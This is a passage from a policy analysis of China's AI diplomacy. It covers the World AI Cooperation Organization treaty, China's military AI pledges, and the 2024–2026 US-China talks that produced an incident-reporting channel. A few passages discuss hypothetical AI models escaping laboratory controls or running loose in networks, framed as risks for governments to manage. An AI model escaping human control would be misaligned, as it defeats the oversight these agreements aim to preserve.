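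China has since been more selective about which international AI statements it signs. When ministers met in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement that included work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier models. China attended but did not sign. In February 2025, it signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, which the United States and Britain refused to endorse. Neither statement was binding, but the Seoul statement, which China did not sign, came closer to defining what would make a model unacceptable.

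In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and policies they need to use AI. It passed by consensus, so the United States did not oppose it. The resolution asks governments to help developing countries and to offer a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. It covers only civilian uses and does not specify how much aid to give.

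A year later Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its 13 points range from data and electricity supply to technical standards. On safety, the government proposed that countries test systems according to risk, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Such exchanges would help reduce risk if they took place. But China did not say what it would share, with whom or how soon, so others cannot judge whether it is falling behind.

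### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a new international body, and this proposal has gone furthest. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

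According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the treaty covers only civilian AI. The organisation is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, coordinate strategies and standards, encourage open-source work and share good practice. It has a council, in which every member sits, and a secretariat. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting a member's companies or limiting what they build.

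China has experience with a stronger body than the AI treaty's, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has carried out hundreds of inspections on its territory. The clearest obligation under the AI treaty is to pay a yearly contribution. The council sets the amount using a scale from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and may also consider each country's ability to pay.

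The organisation's council decides by consensus where it can, but if every effort to agree fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could pass a decision against China's wishes. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day adopt binding principles on AI without needing another treaty. China has therefore accepted, at least on paper, that it could be outvoted in a body that writes rules. The risk looks small, since China is the host, the members are largely countries that want its help, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

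The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, which suggests Beijing wanted to start quickly. Magliveras warns that the organisation's future would be in doubt if few other states joined. He also thinks its promoters are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America. The United States is not a member, so even an ambitious council could not limit most frontier AI companies.

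The day after the signing, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He attached no rule or deadline to this, but he gave figures for Chinese aid. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes, set up AI centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to a weather warning system. These aid commitments are China's most measurable promises on AI, since outsiders can count the places and countries, but none of them requires China to build less AI.

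### Promises about military AI

China made its main promises about weapons in its November 2025 arms control white paper. In it, the State Council Information Office writes that humans must bear ultimate responsibility, that all relevant weapons systems must remain under human control, and that armies must follow international humanitarian law when they use AI. It asks major countries in particular, which include China, to be prudent.

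The Chinese government says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It makes the same promise about nuclear weapons, and has more than doubled its arsenal since 2015 without admitting any breach. After the AI pledge, it says China will develop its military in line with its security needs and global trends in warfare. If other armies adopt more autonomous weapons, China could cite that wording to justify doing the same.

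China asks for much firmer rules elsewhere in the white paper than it does for military AI. It wants a legally binding treaty against weapons in space, for which it and Russia submitted a draft in 2008 and a revised version in 2014, and a verification protocol for biological weapons. For military AI it asks only for a "governance framework based on broad consensus". A ban on weapons in space would constrain the Golden Dome, which Beijing accuses Washington of using to put weapons there, while China is itself investing heavily in military AI and would be constrained by a binding rule on it. The softer language may also reflect the difficulty of defining military AI, which any government would face.

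### Cheap promises or useful ones

China's nuclear diplomacy is broadly similar. Beijing makes universal proposals, such as a no-first-use treaty and the abolition of nuclear weapons, takes them to the UN, and asks the most of the states with the largest arsenals. Clarke (2025), in the University of Technology Sydney's commentary on the white paper, cites Tong Zhao's view that China promotes no-first-use pledges partly to get Washington to accept that the two countries are vulnerable to each other. In AI, however, China does not ask the leading country to cut back. It wants American chips and technology to flow more freely, and has not proposed that American companies train smaller models. Dodge and Hochberg expected Beijing to campaign for global rules and to help design the institutions behind them. It has done both, but the rules it has proposed so far would not slow American companies.

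One reading of this record is that the proposals require little of China and win it friends. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) describes China as a "rule-shaper" that stresses risk reduction and selective transparency to look responsible "without accepting symmetric constraints". In a forum published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the new organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to steer developing countries toward Chinese technology. An offer of training and cheap models appeals to governments that fear exclusion from the AI economy.

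It is less certain how much support this will win. The organisation's 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's membership, and Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join before she is convinced. She says China's earlier attempts to found bodies for technology governance have not been especially successful. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, says Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world is harder to sustain as China's economic power grows. Mokry notes that little is known about how developing countries see China's position on arms control.

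The other reading gives more weight to repetition. China called for human control of AI in 2023 and repeated the call in 2025 with respect to weapons, and Xi Jinping made it publicly in a 2026 speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, points out that Xi went beyond "controllable", a vague word long used in Chinese AI policy, and mentioned "loss of control", which Arcesati understands as AI systems running amok. It was his first known use of the term specifically about AI. Foreign governments can now quote him when they ask what China is doing about the danger.

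A general principle can also become a narrower promise. China endorsed human control over AI in 2023, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No one has shown that the principle led to the agreement, but it made the agreement easy for Beijing to explain.

China's promise that AI will "always" remain under human control could also be used to press it on its open-weight models, because a developer could not recall a very capable one that could act on its own. But in the 2023 initiative China also promised to share AI on open-source terms, and Xi encouraged open source again in July. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models. If it does, it will have to choose between its promises of human control and open source, and stopping companies from publishing dangerous models would disappoint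 many of the countries it has been courting.

The nuclear record is a reason for some caution about holding Beijing to its words. China later dropped the number from its 1982 condition for nuclear cuts, and it could redefine "human control" just as easily, since it has never given the phrase a precise meaning. The second reading is most plausible for rules about how governments use AI, where China could turn a broad principle into a specific promise without giving up much. It gives much less reason to expect a capability limit, because China's texts contain no cap to hold it to.

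### Conduct in 2026

China had an opportunity to support such principles on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China did not sign, although much of this resembles what it had proposed in its own action plan. On the same day, Guo invited more countries to join the organisation in Shanghai.

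China's absence could mean that Beijing cares who writes the rules as much as what they contain, or that it objects to outside testing, which could expose its companies' methods. But the absence is weak evidence for either. Only six governments signed. The United States, Google and Meta did not, although OpenAI and Anthropic did. Washington and Beijing had also agreed in September to warn each other about serious incidents, so China had no general objection to sharing alerts.

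Autonomous weapons are a better test, because governments have spent years trying to agree on a rule requiring human control. They negotiate in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, needs no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can develop beyond what humans expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to weapons with all five features would leave China free to build nearly everything it is likely to need.

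On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that they did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so China could have blocked the decision but did not. That is consistent with its support for human control, but China gave up nothing by agreeing while the definition of a forbidden weapon remained open. A Chinese proposal to drop some of the five features would be much stronger evidence of that support.

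### Why Beijing prefers the UN

In the white paper, the government says that the UN should play the pivotal role in governing AI, and that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones or serve as an excuse for sanctions. This objection to bloc rules reveals a practical concern that the United States and its allies could define safe AI among themselves, then cite the definition to exclude Chinese models and chips from their markets. A UN text would need the agreement of many countries that buy Chinese technology.

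China also has more support at the UN than it would in talks with Washington alone. Since 2021 it has sponsored General Assembly resolutions against what it calls undue restrictions on developing countries' access to technology. Magliveras notes that Asian and African states have long dominated the rhetoric there. In a two-power negotiation, China would be asked to accept the same commitments and inspections as the United States, and could hardly argue that it deserves lighter ones as a developing country.

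There is also a principled case, which other governments can accept without wanting to help China. AI will affect countries that have no part in building it, and they have a reasonable claim to help write the rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He also called the new organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

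The UN is a slow route to capability limits. General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, but Magliveras finds no discussion there of a treaty to regulate AI. A limit on frontier models mainly needs the consent of the United States and China, and involving nearly 200 governments gives each of them more partners to blame for delay. Chinese officials who wanted to avoid a cap without refusing one could put it off for years by insisting that every country take part.

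China prefers to negotiate AI rules through the UN, but it has agreed to discuss AI risks directly with the United States. So far it has limited such bilateral agreements to risk reduction and left broader rules to the UN. It takes a similar approach to nuclear weapons, where it has a launch notification agreement with Russia but insists that disarmament be multilateral.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how the two routes could be combined. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the text together in the 1960s, and the General Assembly endorsed it in 1968. China denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and did not join until 1992. If Washington and Beijing settled a ceiling on training compute and then took it to the UN, China would be doing what it once criticised the superpowers for, asking other countries to accept terms they had not written.

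## What China agreed to and refused in AI talks with the United States, 2024 to 2026

Although Beijing wants the UN to write the main rules on AI, it has also discussed the subject directly with Washington. At a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks. One round followed in 2024, and the next took place in September 2026, under Trump. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed on several risk-reduction measures but no capability limit. As far as is known, neither has proposed one to the other, so China has not had to refuse one.

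### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

In Geneva, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office. Of all the meetings, this one gives the most support to the view that Beijing joins AI talks to gain access to chips.

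Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Both the Chinese and American governments included the Lima commitment in their accounts of the meeting.

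The commitment required little of either country. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval, and the Communist Party guards its command of the armed forces closely. Each country can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or suggest targets, and a faulty warning could mislead the human who makes the decision. No inspector could confirm what happens inside either country's command system. Still, Beijing accepted a rule about its nuclear forces that Washington had asked for, even though Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan.

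### From Busan to Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle their dispute over tariffs and rare earths. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, along with telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, but the wording was too general to bind either side.

In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*, 2026). Specialists were unsure what the dialogue would achieve. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "unexciting and almost unfruitful" on science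 and technology.

The two governments showed little trust in each other the following month. On 22 June China retaliated against the Pentagon's labelling of Chinese technology companies as military. It barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities, including two rare earth companies, and excluded 46 American companies from government purchasing. The next day Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told an audience in New York that the biggest risk in AI was that China would get ahead, which worried him more than safety or unemployment. He also repeated his view that China was willing to talk because the United States led. 观察者网 called his remarks wild talk in its headline. Neither government called off the dialogue.

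### New York and Washington, September 2026

Preparations for Xi's state visit brought the next real discussion of AI. Bessent planned to meet He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York on the weekend of 19 September for several hours of talks that would also cover trade and rare earths. 观察者网, relaying a report by Axios, quoted Bessent as saying he was willing to discuss shared risks and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models.

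By the time the delegations met in New York, the US and Chinese governments had both rejected the American AI companies' call for a slowdown. Stanciuc reported that the American side also excluded chip export controls from the talks.

The talks were part of the trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's summary of the round dealt mostly with tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in standard diplomatic terms, as candid, in-depth and constructive.

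The trade channel has advantages. Its negotiators meet often, whereas the Geneva process met once, and a vice-premier has more authority than the head of a Foreign Ministry department. But public accounts name only economic officials, and Singer's plan for comparing safety tests would need people who run the tests. The channel also puts AI beside tariffs and minerals, on which each side is used to trading concessions. If the trade talks broke down, the AI talks would have nowhere else to continue.

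Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, he told Trump on the 24th that the two countries should draw on their strengths instead of guarding against each other, that they should jointly prevent misuse of AI, and that humans must keep control of it. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own list a few hours later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

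The two texts agree on the substance, which is a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still calls it AI. The name itself is unimportant, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful about any agreement that only one government has described.

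The incident channel was mainly an American request, and Berkowitz reported that Bessent had concentrated on it in the New York talks. Beijing did not regard a dialogue between two countries as a substitute for global rules. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI, Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He described the dialogue as integral to a relationship of "strategic stability". Americans usually use that phrase for the nuclear balance, but Guo used it for the whole relationship.

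### What the November round was supposed to settle

The agreement did not say which incidents either side would have to report. On this point a Chinese account was more detailed than the American ones. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, cited people connected with the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. It saw three subjects for the talks:

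- What counts as a major risk, and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control.
- Which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report one.
- How to give China a full part in AI discussions and bring in more countries.

The second item would oblige the two governments to use the channel, rather than just give them a way to talk. Dodge and Hochberg would not expect a Chinese outlet close to the state to ask for consequences when a government stays silent, although a commentary does not commit Beijing to anything. Neither government has said whether it would have had to report that summer's incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

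Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and methods for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also reports him saying that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

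A week after the speech, the round had still not taken place. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum AI safety guardrails, but did not include its text or describe the guardrails.

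Bessent gave the most specific account of what the leaders agreed. In an interview with CNBC on 20 November, he said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone that chooses its own target. This is an American account, and Beijing is not known to have published the same commitment, although the commitment fits what Xi said in Shenzhen.

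By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the promised round of the dialogue had taken place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have served as the November exchange, officials may have met quietly, or the round may have been delayed. If it was delayed, the channel still has no agreed definition of an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

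### Capability limits and risk reduction

None of the seven meetings produced a limit on what either country may build.

| Meeting | Who took part | Result on AI | Type | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Diplomats and security officials | No agreement | None | – |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Risk reduction | No |
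| Busan, October 2025 | Trump and Xi | General intention to cooperate | Neither | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | A government dialogue on AI | Risk reduction | Yes, by whether it meets |
| New York, September 2026 | Economic officials | First AI talks in the trade channel | Risk reduction | Yes, it met |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Risk reduction | Partly, after an incident |
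| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Humans involved in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Risk reduction | No |

The two statements on human control are the hardest to classify because they restrict how an army may use AI. But they set no caps, so a country could keep both promises while building the most capable models and weapons it could afford. They belong with risk reduction because their purpose is to lower the chance that a machine starts a war.

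### What Beijing accepted for AI and resisted for nuclear forces

China has no agreement to notify the United States of missile launches, and it dropped the 2023 nuclear consultation after one meeting. On AI, it agreed to a dialogue in May 2026 and to an incident channel four months later. In both fields the United States asked for measures that would not limit China's capabilities, but Beijing readily agreed only in AI.

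China probably finds the AI channel easier to accept than a launch notification agreement partly because it has to reveal less. As the two governments have described the channel, China need not reveal anything until an incident happens, and it decides what counts as an incident. China may also receive more useful warnings than it sends, since the strongest models are American.

The AI channel also resembles a nuclear agreement that China did accept. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments negotiated a convention that requires a country to report a reactor accident if radiation could cross its borders. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. China joined in 1987, so it was willing to warn others about civilian accidents long before it was willing to discuss its arsenal. The escape of a commercial AI model is more like a reactor accident than a missile launch.

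Beijing has accepted some nuclear and military channels with Washington, which weakens the comparison with nuclear talks. The two countries agreed to a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In November 2026, two months after it accepted the AI channel, Beijing joined Washington and Moscow in announcing a dialogue on nuclear risk. If China was becoming more open to risk reduction in both fields, the cause may be its relationship with Trump, and the AI talks would then be weaker evidence that Beijing thinks differently about AI than about nuclear weapons.

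### Whether the channel would work

China has left American calls unanswered before. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. After the balloon incident of 2023, the telephone link was working, but China's defence ministry refused the American call in protest, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

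An AI incident might be different. If an American model were loose in Chinese networks, Beijing would want the call, because Washington would know things about the model that would help stop it. An escape from a Chinese laboratory would be harder, because Chinese officials would have to decide, probably before they understood what had happened, whether to admit a failure to a rival that has just tightened its chip controls. American officials in the same position would also be tempted to wait. The main worry is therefore that neither side calls, and we can learn little about that from the 2001 and 2023 cases.

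Beijing has also suspended whole dialogues. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and illegal drugs. Climate talks resumed within months, but the military talks took more than a year to resume. The nuclear consultation also ended over Taiwan. Guo's description of the AI dialogue as part of the wider relationship suggests that China could suspend it too.

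The AI dialogue has so far survived economic disputes. It continued after the sanctions of June 2026, and Xi received Trump three days after Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. But no crisis over Taiwan has tested it, and disputes over Taiwan ended the earlier dialogues.

The September 2015 agreement on cyber theft shows that a promise from Beijing can work for a while. Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, and they set up a hotline for disputes. The Obama administration had been preparing sanctions, which gave Beijing a reason to sign. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun about a year before the pledge. In November 2018, during the trade war, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National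 Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

McGuire could cite this history for his view that Beijing complies when it fears punishment. It can also support a milder conclusion, that China reduced its hacking while relations were good and the agreement was useful to it. For the AI channel, the more important difference is that problems would be harder to detect from outside. American companies could find Chinese hackers in their own networks, so Washington could judge whether China was keeping its pledge. If a model escaped its controls in a Chinese laboratory, outsiders might not notice, and Beijing could not see into an American laboratory either.

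### Kimmel's survey

Kimmel also asked thirteen people with experience of such talks, seven former officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics for discussion.

Their judgement is worth having because they know what happens when a proposal reaches the other delegation, but thirteen ratings are very few. If ten of the thirteen considered a topic promising, the share of specialists who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 95 per cent, even if Kimmel had drawn the thirteen at random from a large group. Comparisons between the former officials and the others are weaker still. For example, five of the seven officials but only two of the six others might favour a topic. If the two groups really thought alike, chance would produce a lead that large among the officials about one time in five, so a couple of such gaps across twelve topics would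 be no surprise.

Who answered Kimmel's survey matters as much as how many did. People who have spent years in dialogues are more likely than others to believe in them, and former officials no longer decide what their governments accept. The survey is best read as advice from experienced people on where to begin.

### How the predictions have fared

Singer's prediction of narrow agreements fits the record best. He expected that the two governments could discuss extreme risks without trading chips for safety, and in September they agreed on a channel for incidents with chip controls off the agenda. If Bessent described it accurately, the Shenzhen statement on military decisions also extends the Lima commitment, which Sun Chenghao had proposed building on. But the two governments are not known to have exchanged testing methods, the step Singer put first.

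Kimmel's prediction has been nearly as accurate. He expected China to keep competing, avoid a treaty and perhaps share some information, which matches what happened in 2026. Singer and Kimmel disagree about how much Beijing cares about the dangers, and the agreement requires too little of Beijing to show which of them is right.

The evidence that Beijing negotiates for advantage is mixed. McGuire thought that China wanted an AI dialogue mainly to gain access to technology. Its behaviour in Geneva supports his view, but its acceptance of the September agreement without getting chips does not. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that Washington will license to them, because China was trying to build its own. He has an interest in playing down the dispute over chips, but if he is right, Beijing wants American chips less than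 McGuire supposes. McGuire could answer that China got tariff cuts and a longer truce from the same negotiations, and may have accepted the AI agreement partly in exchange for them. Dodge and Hochberg's accusation that China would sign a limit and cheat is untested, because no such limit has been agreed.

American conduct best supports the view that the technology itself is the obstacle. While it was ahead, Washington rejected a slowdown, opposed global rules and kept its own models out of the bargaining. Sheehan expected each government to manage the risks at home and to use talks to help both do it a little better. The 2026 agreements provide for roughly that, and Trump has shown no more interest than Xi in going further.
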